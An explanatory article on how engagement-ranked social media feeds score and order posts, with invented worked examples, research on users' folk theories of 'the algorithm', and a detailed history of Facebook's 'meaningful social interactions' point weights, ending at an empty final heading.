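# What engagement-ranked feeds reward, and what people say they reward

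## How does a social media feed decide what to show first?

A social media feed is the list of posts or videos that an app shows a user, in an order that software chooses. Early networks such as Twitter and Instagram mostly showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. That worked less well once people followed more accounts than they could read. Instagram reported that by 2016, the year it began ranking posts, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, a figure cited in computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Most large platforms now rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, which means any recorded reaction, such as a like, a reply, a share, a click or time spent viewing. When a user opens the app, software predicts how they would react to each post, combines those predictions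 into one score per post, and puts the highest-scoring posts near the top.

People who use or write about social media feeds often explain what the feeds show by saying that "the algorithm" wants outrage, replies, or another hour of viewing. To judge such a claim, readers need to know which part of the system it could be true of. The parts are not especially hard to understand, and they are much the same across companies.

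### One request, step by step

X (Twitter until 2023) is the easiest system to follow because the company has published much of its code, with releases in 2023, 2025 and 2026. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what happens in the 2025 version when a user opens the For You page, X's main feed.

A feed first narrows the available posts to a shortlist. Twitter said in 2023 that it received roughly 500 million new posts a day, which is far too many to run through a large model for every visitor. Methods that need less computation therefore pick out about 1,700 candidates. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow, through about 35 sources that look for posts resembling what the user, or people with similar tastes, reacted to before. Facebook has traditionally drawn its candidates from the user's own connections. Facebook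 (2021) described a starting pool of everything the user's friends, groups and pages had shared since the last login, plus some older posts the user hadn't seen. The pool averaged more than 1,000 posts per user per day, and a lightweight model cut it to about 500, the only posts to get a full score.

Filters then remove some posts before they are scored. On X, these include duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts older than 48 hours. Other filters, such as those for spam or gore, run after scoring.

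In the next step, which takes the most computation, a large model estimates the probability that the user will like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it and so on, for 15 actions in the 2025 code. The system combines the 15 numbers into a score. X then lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It also lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one high in the list, so that one account does not fill the screen. Facebook makes a last pass to avoid, for example, several videos in a row.

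Finally, the software places advertisements, suggested accounts and other modules among the ranked posts. In 2023 Twitter ran this whole sequence about five billion times a day, in under 1.5 seconds on average. Each run used 220 seconds of processor time, so the work had to be shared among many machines.

### The score

The formula at the centre of all this is short:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … and so on for every action

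Each probability is the model's estimate of how likely this viewer is to take one action on this post, and each weight sets how much that action counts. Facebook's engineers gave this formula for their News Feed in 2021. X (2026) gives the same one in the notes to its May code release, with negative weights on actions that signal dislike, such as blocking, muting or reporting. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces a leaked TikTok formula that has the same form, except that one of its terms is a video's expected playing time, which is an amount and not a probability.

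*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the two factors in each product as a forecast of the reaction and the platform's judgment of what that reaction is worth.

The forecasts come from past behaviour. Whenever the app shows someone a post, it records what the person did, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those records as closely as possible. Narayanan summarises the logic as a question: when people like this one came across posts like this one, what did they do? If some kind of post reliably draws replies from some kind of person, the model will tend to learn that pattern from the data, whether or not any employee has noticed it. Nobody at the company writes a rule that people who like sourdough will like rye, and the companies' psychologists don't program in a list of things that hook people, though they may well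 help to design the buttons.

These forecasts are also far from certain. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with only a little over 5% on TikTok. The models do better in the aggregate, at finding posts that many people will react to or the small group that will care about a niche post.

Employees usually choose the weights by looking at experiments, user surveys and their own sense of what is good for the product, and they revise them often, according to Milli and colleagues. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on Twitter's 2023 code release, Narayanan points out that Twitter stored the weights apart from the code because staff needed to adjust them frequently, so it had to publish them separately.

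The weight on a like may not be a single number on Facebook, however. Facebook's engineers wrote the formula so that weights could differ from viewer to viewer, reasoning that some people express themselves through likes and others through comments. A person still decides that the weights should vary and how, but a calculation may set the value for a given user.

### Two posts and three actions

In this invented example, which uses rounder and larger numbers than a real feed would, Ana opens an app that predicts likes, replies and shares. Either a friend's photo of a new puppy or a neighbour's complaint about a cycle lane could appear at the top of her feed. The company gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 1 and a share 3, then later raises the weight of a reply to 4.

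| Post | Chance Ana likes it | Chance she replies | Chance she shares it | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photo | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Cycle lane complaint | 3% | 4% | 2% | 0.13 | 0.25 |

With the lower reply weight, the puppy post scores 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.14 and narrowly wins. With the higher weight, the complaint scores 0.03 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.25 and wins easily. Ana, the posts and the model's forecasts about her are the same in both cases. The complaint moves ahead once the reply weight passes 1⅓.

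The reply weight of 4 multiplies the feed's forecast of whether Ana will reply, not the number of replies a post already has. Suppose the puppy photo has 900 likes and 10 replies, the complaint has 40 likes and 60 replies, and nobody has shared either. If the feed multiplied those totals by the weights, the puppy would score 940 points and the complaint 280, so the puppy would come first for everyone. Because the feed uses forecasts about Ana instead, it shows her the complaint first.

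Ben is as likely as Ana to like and share each of the two posts, but he almost never replies to anything, so his chance of replying is 0.1% for both. With the reply weight still at 4, his scores are 0.134 for the puppy and 0.094 for the complaint. This is the reverse of Ana's order, even though the posts, their totals and the weights are the same. Facebook's engineers mention as an advantage of the formula that if a person rarely takes an action, it automatically plays little part in that person's ranking.

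The likes a post already has affect its ranking indirectly, through predictions of how each viewer will respond. Meta, Facebook's owner, lists a post's total likes and comments among the thousands of signals it uses to make these predictions. A post with 900 likes may therefore get a higher predicted chance of a like from Ana if the records show that people similar to her tend to like posts that many others have liked. The model learns how much to raise the prediction, which could be a lot for one viewer and very little for another.

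Because the formula multiplies each weight by a predicted chance, the weight alone is also a poor guide to how much an action matters. If reports have a weight of −100 and Ana has a 0.01% chance of reporting a post, that takes only 0.01 off the score. And because the formula adds its terms, a higher chance of one action can make up for a lower chance of another. Li and Gao describe this as a fixed exchange rate. In the example with the higher weight, adding four percentage points to the predicted chance of a like raises the score as much as adding one point to the predicted chance of a reply.

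A post's score determines its place in one queue relative to the other posts there that day, not the size of its audience. Doubling the score may move the post above all the others or none of them, and Narayanan warns against assuming that it doubles the post's reach.

### The tests above the score

On a large platform, someone who proposes a reply weight of 4 would normally have to run an A/B test before it could become permanent. The company gives the new weight to a random sample of users, keeps the old weight for a comparable group, and later compares the two. If the measures it cares about have improved, everyone gets the new weight. If not, the old one usually stays, even if the new one produced more replies.

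Companies decide whether to launch a change using company-wide measures called launch metrics, which differ from the actions in the score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, distinguishes four levels at which a company can be said to maximize something. The lowest level is the predictions in the score, such as the probability of a click. The second is the launch metrics, which typically decide a launch after one or two weeks. The third is the goals that teams may have over six to twelve months, which they check against a group of users who never received the new features. The highest is the aims for the whole company, such as revenue or the number of people who open the app each day. The claim that Facebook maximizes engagement could therefore be true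 at one level and false at another.

Ranking by engagement was itself selected this way. Tom Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that platforms do it because it keeps people coming back. Experiments support this fairly consistently. When researchers moved some users to a roughly time-ordered feed for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a time-ordered feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with ranked feeds. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ranked feeds also used quality scores and many other terms, which may account for some of the difference.

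A platform may weaken a ranking change that works as intended if the change hurts a metric used to decide what to launch. Narayanan recounts that in early 2021, Facebook trained a model on survey answers to recognize posts that users considered "bad for the world", and used it to rank such posts lower. The first version suppressed objectionable content but also led people to open the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. Someone looking only at the ranking score would have seen that bad posts were demoted, but not why the demotion was so mild.

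The length of a test also affects its result. Facebook once removed several quality terms, including a penalty on clickbait, for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month the group was more active on most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. A two-week test would probably have made dropping the penalty look like the better choice. Companies do run long tests, but one that makes changes all the time can run only a few, and individual teams often have short-run engagement targets, as Cunningham notes. Finding the weights that would best keep users over the long run is also an unsolved statistical problem, since each combination would need its own large, slow experiment.

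An A/B test relies on the assumption that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, so it would miss some effects however long it ran. If a ranking change made public debate worse, it would do so for both groups, and comparing them might show no difference.

### Where a want could be

Narayanan explains that every large platform uses a suite of algorithms, though he and engineers say "the algorithm" for convenience. Meta counts more than 100 prediction models in Facebook's feed ranking alone. The X code that Bekavac and Mayer audited has roughly 615,000 lines spread over dozens of services. It relies on outside models for the decisive calculations, and X did not release those models.

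Suppose Ana's feed has filled up with quarrels. The company may have put a large weight on replies. Or the weight may be modest, but the model predicts that Ana in particular will reply to quarrels. One of the sources that build the shortlist could be bringing in too many busy threads from strangers. Or a team may have tried a calmer ranking two years ago and abandoned it when daily visits fell. Different people would be responsible in each case, some of whom may never have thought about quarrels, and fixing one part could leave the others unchanged. Saying "the algorithm wants conflict" doesn't distinguish between these four explanations.

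Reading the code does not always show which explanation is right. In X's 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of 0.0, so the puppy and the cycle lane would tie at zero on the defaults alone. The system loads the working values from outside the code when it runs, and they can differ between groups of users in an experiment.

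## What do people say the algorithm wants, and how can such a claim be checked?

Hardly anyone who explains a feed has seen its code or its weights. People infer how it works from what they see on their screens, what friends tell them, and what they suppose the company's goals are. An informal explanation like this is a folk account, which researchers call a folk theory.

### What users believe

In the mid-2010s many Facebook users had no theory of how the feed chose posts, because they didn't know that it left any out. For *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, a sample that roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race and income. They asked each participant whether a public post from an imaginary friend would appear in their News Feed. The answers showed that 25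 of the 40 (62.5%) didn't know Facebook filtered the feed. These participants thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

The researchers then showed everyone a tool called FeedVis, which set a participant's feed beside everything their friends had posted over up to a week. Some participants found posts by people they had assumed never posted or had left Facebook. A few had taken a friend's silence to mean the two of them weren't close.

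Years of membership, number of friends and the proportion of posts hidden made no noticeable difference to whether people knew about the filter. Those who knew opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the rest. They included all seven participants who ran a page or group and could see how many people each post reached. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up, and 83% of those said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some switched to the "Most Recent" setting, and others became choosier about what they liked.

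A separate paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), identified ten theories that participants held about the filter. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* lists them all. One was that the more you interact with a person, the more you see of them. Others were that posts with many likes reach more people, that plain text reaches more people than photos, that new friends' posts are shown more at first, or that Facebook picks posts at random. When asked how they would take control of their feeds, participants used only two of the ten theories: interacting with people and adjusting the settings. Eight of the 40 could think of no way to do it.

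Most of these theories are about inputs, and a couple are roughly right. The forecasts in the score do use past interactions, and a post's total likes are one of the signals. Only one theory, which the researchers named the Eye of Providence, treats the system as something like a mind. It holds that Facebook is all-seeing and unknowable.

Motives are more prominent in research on YouTube. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 18 viewers in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany, who attributed their recommendations to four actors: themselves, other users, the algorithm and the company. The paper also describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues, in which people who make videos for a living pictured the algorithm as an agent who finds them work, a gatekeeper they have to bribe, or a drug dealer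 who keeps viewers addicted.

### How the theories form, and why they last

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. Each participant arranged cards to show what they thought decided who saw their posts, then received extra cards with factors they hadn't mentioned. Most (89%) based at least part of their theory on watching the platform itself, and half combined this with outside sources such as friends or articles. Participants filled some of the gaps by guessing at the company's interests. One reasoned that Instagram must put celebrities and verified accounts first because they bring in money.

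Of the 28 participants, 17 were open to revising their theories. Eight were not, and they tended to be the ones who relied on their own observation. People can also keep a theory because it is useful. A student from India decided that hashtags were the main driver of distribution on Instagram, started using them, and got more attention from the people the student hoped to reach. DeVito and colleagues describe the theory as good enough for its purpose, whether or not it was correct. Quartz mentions a similar finding from a 1986 study of home heating. People who think that turning a thermostat further makes heat flow faster are wrong about the mechanism, but in some cases they use less energy than people who understand it.

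Americans seem to agree widely on what spreads. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* surveyed a nationally representative sample of 511 Americans. Respondents thought divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't, and that accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but weren't likely to. These views varied little with political orientation.

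People's claims about what the algorithm wants are good evidence of what they believe and dislike, but weak evidence about ranking. A post can go viral even on a time-ordered feed if enough people share it. People also misjudge what they see. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) asked people on Twitter how outraged they had been when they wrote their posts, and found that other users perceived more outrage than the posters reported.

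People also don't notice everything that affects their own choices. In Chan, Choi and colleagues' *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 participants picked posts they would like to read from screenshots of a popular Reddit feed. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to sixth to tenth place cut its odds of being picked by about 40%, yet participants rarely named position as a reason.

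### Can anyone work out a ranking by watching it?

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people can predict how an algorithm ranks posts in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026). They built 25 ranking algorithms and assigned each of 1,250 people to one of them. Participants saw political posts from Twitter in ranked order, with no explanation of the ranking. They practised with feedback on pairs of new posts, then predicted without feedback which post of each pair would rank higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

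The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm correctly only if it was available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if its basis comes readily to mind, which is true of likes but not of the number of commas. It is compact if one idea covers it, and aligned if the person and the software apply that idea the same way. Five algorithms met all three conditions: most likes, most recent, most toxic, most factual in presentation, and best written. Participants predicted these correctly 85% of the time, against 54% for the other twenty. The lowest result among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the twenty was 61.6%.

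People could predict the order when a large language model rated the writing, but almost no one could when the order depended on a simple count of first-person pronouns, so computational complexity wasn't what made a ranking hard to predict.

Participants who misidentified the algorithm mostly guessed something they could see on the screen. Among those whose algorithm had nothing to do with engagement, 44% thought that it did, while 6% suspected controversy. A wrong idea could still predict the order of posts very well. For the pairs in the test, ranking by replies, retweets or views would have given exactly the same answers as ranking by likes. In the writing-quality condition, putting the less toxic post first would have matched the real order 85% of the time, so a participant who wrongly concluded that the algorithm ranked by civility could have been right on most pairs.

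Real feeds are probably harder to work out than most of these. Popowski and colleagues tested few algorithms that platforms use and none that personalise, and each participant had about 20 minutes. A score that combines 15 forecasts with unequal weights is hardly compact, and a user who correctly says the feed rewards engagement still can't reproduce the weights. A theory such as "the algorithm shows what the platform wants users to see" predicts very little, but the researchers note that it survives under these conditions because it can explain any feed after the fact.

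Explaining how an algorithm works may not settle such claims either. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied software that estimates emotion from a person's writing. Seeing how the software treated each word helped people who had no idea how it worked, but could undermine the confidence of people who already had a theory, because they focused on the software's mistakes. Whether explaining a feed would produce the same reaction is an open question.

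### Seven accounts to test

These accounts recur in public argument about feeds:

- The algorithm wants outrage, so angry and divisive posts get more exposure than calm ones.
- It shows you what you want, and if you dislike your feed you should look at your own habits.
- It wants you hooked, and ranks highest whatever keeps you on the app, whether or not you are glad of it later.
- One reply is worth so many likes, and people who post should chase reactions accordingly.
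- It buries some accounts and favours its owner.
- It tries to change you into someone whose attention is easier to predict or hold.
- It makes people post angrier things, because they learn that anger gets a response.

Commentators often propose a mechanism for the first claim. Brookings' *How social media platforms can reduce polarization* gives one that is specific enough to check, arguing that algorithms tend to favour hostility towards an opposing group because negativity and outrage help posts go viral.

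### Measuring the pressure on a trait

A trait is under real pressure if adding more of it to a post, and changing nothing else, raises the exposure the post can expect. Within the score, the weights stay fixed and the trait acts by changing the forecasts, so the pressure is:

change in score = (weight₁ × change in probability₁) + (weight₂ × change in probability₂) + … and so on for every action

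Suppose Ana's neighbour angrily rewrites the complaint about the cycle lane. The invented feed still weights a like at 1, a reply at 4 and a share at 3, and it now also weights a block at −40.

| Action | Weight | Chance for Ana, polite version | Chance for Ana, furious version | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 3% | 2% | −0.01 |
| Reply | 4 | 4% | 6% | +0.08 |
| Share | 3 | 2% | 3% | +0.03 |
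| Block | −40 | 0.1% | 0.3% | −0.08 |

The changes add up to +0.02, so the furious version scores slightly higher than the polite one. Fury makes Ana more likely to reply but also more likely to block the neighbour, and the weights determine which effect is larger. If the company set the weight on a block at −50, the two versions would score the same. At −60, the total would be −0.02 and the polite version would score higher.

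Ben almost never replies. For him, the furious version loses 0.06 if a block has a weight of −40 and the other forecasts change as they do for Ana. The same feed therefore rewards anger when it ranks posts for Ana but penalises it when it ranks them for Ben, so a general claim that it rewards outrage has to be about the average over everyone who might see the post.

If people reply more to sarcasm but the model can't detect it, the score doesn't reward sarcasm, at least until the first replies come in. The model may also learn that a certain author draws replies, in which case that author's calm posts score higher too.

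Evidence about a single action fills in only one row of the table. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that users were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. This makes a positive entry for shares plausible but leaves the entry for blocks empty. Posts about opponents may also differ from other posts in ways other than hostility.

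Counting the reactions to posts at the top of a ranked feed is even riskier, because a post gets some of its engagement from its position, as Chan and colleagues' experiment indicates. If angry posts at the top have the most replies, the ranking may be part of the reason.

### Where the pressure can enter

The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought that engagement-based feeds promoted provocative posts. They gave three reasons: controversy draws engagement, engagement earns the platform money, and the algorithm amplifies very active users because they engage more. All three could be true, but they concern different parts of the system and require different evidence.

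The easiest claims to check are about explicit rewards, meaning weights on named actions. The weights in use show whether a reply counts for more than a like, at least for the date and group of users they apply to. Default values of zero, like those in X's 2025 release, don't show this. Weights alone can't confirm that a feed rewards anger unless the company has given a weight to an action that represents anger.

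With a learned reward, the score favours a trait that the code doesn't explicitly reward, because the trait raises the forecast of something that has a weight. One good test compares the ranked feed with what the same users would have seen in time order. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for Twitter. If angry posts fill more of the ranked feed, the ranking system as a whole amplifies them relative to time order, but the cause could still be the shortlist or a filter. To trace it to the score, someone with access would have to lower the weight on replies and see whether angry posts become less common, or give the model pairs of posts that differ only in tone. If the forecasts were the same for both posts in each pair, the claim of a learned reward for tone would fail.

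Evidence of pressure from a launch metric can be found in records of what a team tried, how visits or time spent changed, and what the company did next. For example, Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" demotion after people opened the app less. If a company regularly kept changes that reduced visits, that would be evidence against the claim that the metric was driving its decisions.

A rule outside the score is a filter, a multiplier or a manual boost, and code or an internal message can confirm that one exists. A poster's own statistics usually aren't enough, because a sudden drop in views looks much the same whether an employee has restricted the account or the model's predictions have fallen because followers are losing interest. Ruling out a hidden rule is harder than finding one because it requires access to the complete running system, including any lists and settings the company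 keeps apart from the code.

Finally, a feed may get angrier because of how people who post respond to it. If they learn that anger gets replies, they may write more angry posts, and more of these will then be available to the feed however it ranks them. Comparing a ranked feed with a time-ordered one would miss this effect, because both draw on the same stock of posts. To detect it, researchers need to follow what the same people write before and after a change in the reactions they receive. If their writing stays the same while the feed gets angrier, something else is causing the increase.

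Checking the claim "It shows you what you want" also requires asking viewers which posts they would choose. That is what "want" means here, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal it.

### When "wants" is harmless

People say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees without misleading anyone. "The algorithm wants replies" can be just as harmless if the speaker means that a post ranks higher when it is more likely to get a reply, and would drop the claim if the weight on replies turned out to be zero.

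The word "wants" causes trouble when people take it to mean that the algorithm pursues goals as a person does. If the company cuts the weight on replies to zero, the system ranks posts by the remaining factors. It doesn't look for another way to get replies, as a person who wanted them would. Someone who expects the system to work around such a change may dismiss it as pointless when it could work quite well.

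The staff who run the tests show a kind of persistence. If daily visits fall after a team cuts a weight, the team may restore it or try another change with a similar effect.

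## What did Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula reward?

Around the start of 2018, Facebook began ranking its News Feed by what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Each like, comment or share counted for a fixed number of points. Facebook didn't publish the point values, but they became public in the autumn of 2021, when newspapers reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had disclosed to US regulators and Congress.

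### Why Facebook wanted a new formula

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change on 11 January 2018 as a benefit to users. In a post quoted by Fortune (2018), he told product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and to help people have more meaningful social interactions. The feed would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. Mosseri (2018) described a shift towards connecting with people and away from "consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research linking contact with other people to happiness and health, and said passively watching videos or reading articles might not have the same effect. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

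The company's announcement didn't mention that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. Hagey and Horwitz report the drop in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked documents. People had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped that decline. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams never really found out why the numbers had dropped, though they concluded that video and other professional content had probably played a part.

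Both reasons can be true. In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. A few weeks after the announcement, Zuckerberg also gave a business reason in public. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) quotes him as saying that time people spend interacting in the feed is "more profitable" than time they spend on video or news, because they put up with ads to see things they care about. Earlier changes, including some to video recommendations, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or 5%.

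Facebook accepted a drop in time spent in the hope of getting more comments and more daily visitors. It was still trying to keep its users, but it measured success differently, so this episode doesn't fit well with the claim that the algorithm is designed to maximize minutes.

### How staff chose the points

Facebook settled on the new goal in November 2017 and had a first version of the formula by the end of December. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from that December in which staff explained how, in little more than a month, they had decided how much a comment should count compared with a like.

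In a survey, more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries said which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Their answers depended more on who the other person was than on the type of interaction. Many didn't much value having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

Staff also looked at experiments in which some posts received a few more likes than usual and others a few more comments. They used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The points therefore reflected, at least partly, how well each kind of feedback encouraged people to keep posting. That made sense for a company worried about a shortage of original posts, but encouraging people to post is different from showing people posts they are glad to see.

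Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the survey work looked limited, since the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman said the company had done significant research and had tested the formula three times on some users, at different strengths, before launch. She also said MSI wasn't a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had counted in the ranking before.

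### The points

Metz, and Hagey and Horwitz, report nearly the same scale for early 2018. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a short summary of the leaked figures, adds that text comments earned 15 to 30 points, depending on their length.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Short comment | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |
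| Reply to an event invitation | 15 or 30 |

The last row has two values because the reports differ. Metz reports 15 points for saying one will attend an event, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30 for that and 5 for replying to an invite.

A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A share or message could also qualify by including a photo or video. A long insult therefore counted as much as a long message of sympathy.

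Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. This part of the formula most directly carried out the promise about friends and family.

Facebook used MSI points as weights in ranking. Staff also added up the points for interactions that had happened and used the total as a launch metric. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note about a test in countries at risk of violence, lists MSI among the "core growth metrics" that the test would track. A team that wanted to show people fewer arguments could therefore expect its change to look worse on one of the company's main measures, because people comment on arguments.

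### A birthday photo and a school closure

Suppose either of two posts could appear at the top of Ana's feed in early 2018. Her cousin has posted a photo of their grandmother's eightieth birthday. An old school friend has posted a news story about a plan to close the town's secondary school, and people are arguing in the comments. The chances below are invented, and the multiplier for friends and relatives is assumed to be 1.

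| Action | Points | Chance, birthday photo | Adds to score | Chance, news story | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 6% | 0.06 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 8% | 0.40 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Short comment | 15 | 4% | 0.60 | 1% | 0.15 |
| Long comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 5% | 1.50 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 0 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Reshare with a long remark | 30 | 0% | 0 | 1% | 0.30 |
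| **Total** | | | **1.60** | | **2.56** |

The news story scores higher, even though Ana is much more likely to respond to the photo. Over half of the story's score comes from the 5% chance that she will write a long comment. If she comments on the photo, she will probably write "Happy birthday!", which is too short to count as significant and gets half as many points as a long comment.

The result depends on who posted the story. If Ana's chances of reacting stayed the same, the same story from someone she knew only through a group would score half as much, 1.28, and the photo would come first. From a stranger, it would score 0.77. The formula favoured friends and family over strangers, as Facebook had promised. But among posts from people Ana knew, it favoured whatever would get her to write at length, which people do when they disagree, and also when a friend is ill or asks for advice.

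Scores in the real feed were much larger because many other factors went into them. In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report that the average post scored a few hundred, but that in 2019 a data scientist found there was no upper limit. A few posts scored as much as a billion. Facebook had a separate rule that could halve the score of a post its systems judged to be bad, but half a billion points was still more than enough to reach the top of the feed.

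### Points for what other people would do

The table covers only Ana's own reactions. Another part of the score, "downstream MSI", covered what would happen after she shared a post. Hagey and Horwitz explain that a post was more likely to appear in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook staff describe a "Downstream Share MSI" model whose contribution to the ranking they could remove separately.

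The news reports don't include the formula for this part, but the simplest version would multiply the chance that Ana shares a post by the points her share is expected to bring in. Ana has a 4% chance of sharing the school story, with or without a remark. If the model predicts that her share will bring in four long comments from her friends, worth 120 points in total, the story gains 4% of that, or 4.8 points. This is more than the combined value of all Ana's own likely reactions. The birthday photo gains nothing, since she wouldn't share it.

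In this version, downstream points could also cancel out the discount for strangers. Suppose the school story came from someone Ana had never met. Her own reactions would be worth only 0.77, but if her friends' comments on her share counted in full, the story would score 5.57 and easily outrank her cousin's photo. Facebook may have scaled the downstream points down, so the effect in the real feed could have been quite different.

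A company trying to increase interaction across its whole network has an obvious reason to count these later comments. But a post could then rank highly in Ana's feed because showing it to her could lead other people to comment, even if she had little interest in it herself. That is hard to reconcile with the popular account that the feed shows you what you want.

Facebook removed the downstream part for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after doing so had reduced the spread of false content in early tests. The company later considered removing it more widely.

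### The angry reaction, from five likes to none

Facebook's formula gave five times the weight of a like to each of the five emoji reactions introduced in 2016, which were "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". The most widely repeated version of this fact mentions only anger, as in The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Washington Post's headline for giving the same impression, although the Post's article mentions early on that all five emoji had the extra weight. Facebook never gave "angry" more weight than the other four, and staff eventually gave it less.

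Anger was also the least used reaction. According to a 2020 document that Merrill and Oremus cite, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and the like button 63 billion times. At five points each, a week of angry clicks would total about 2 billion points, compared with 55 billion for "love". The weight could still make a large difference to posts where angry clicks were concentrated.

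Facebook gave reactions their five-point weight in 2017. Staff reasoned that a reaction took more effort than a like and showed that a post had made a stronger impression. They also hoped reactions would help reverse the decline in posting and conversation. Facebook often put high weights on new features it wanted people to use, and the weight for live video went as high as 600 times. In public, the company said reactions counted "a little more than likes".

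In documents quoted by Nieman Lab (2021), an employee asked at the time whether the new weight would fill the feed with controversial posts at the expense of agreeable ones. A colleague replied that it was possible. People also used the angry face to object to posts. Zuckerberg once suggested this use in a public comment, but the formula counted the click as a reason to show similar posts more often.

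In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. In April 2019 it introduced a way of demoting posts that received a disproportionate number of angry reactions, though it is unclear from the documents where it was used or what it achieved. Over the rest of 2019, some staff argued for cutting the weight of "angry", "wow" and "haha", which appeared more often on toxic posts and misinformation. They pointed out that this would be easier than building software to recognise toxic comments, and would raise fewer policy concerns.

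Others were reluctant to have the company rank emotions. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another noted that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that make people angry. At the last minute, managers dropped a plan for different weights, and an employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won. The reason given for this delay was unease about judging feelings, with no mention of a fear that people would use Facebook less.

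In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. By then its researchers had found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This finding supported the cut by MSI's own standard, since staff had based the original points partly on the feedback people valued receiving.

The last step was to weight the "angry" reaction separately from the others. A proposal dated 31 July 2020 set its weight at zero, after staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Facebook announced the change internally on 15 September, to take effect around 1 October. The weight of a "love" reaction rose to two likes. Single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed, went from 15 likes each to zero.

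Merrill and Oremus report that after the weight reached zero, the company's data scientists found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and that their activity hadn't changed. The article gives no figures for the reductions, and some of the improvement may have come from several other weights that Facebook adjusted in the same round. Still, the unchanged activity suggests that Facebook had not needed this reward to keep people using the site.

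Setting the weight of "angry" to zero did not stop the formula from favoring quarrels. Suppose every reaction to the school story is "angry" and every reaction to the birthday photo is "love". With the new weights for those two reactions, and leaving out the downstream part, the story scores 2.16 and the photo 1.36, so the story still comes first. Its lead depends mostly on comments, which were worth up to six times as much as an emoji reaction in 2018. Twitter later turned out to weight replies heavily too.

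### What is known about the ranking since then

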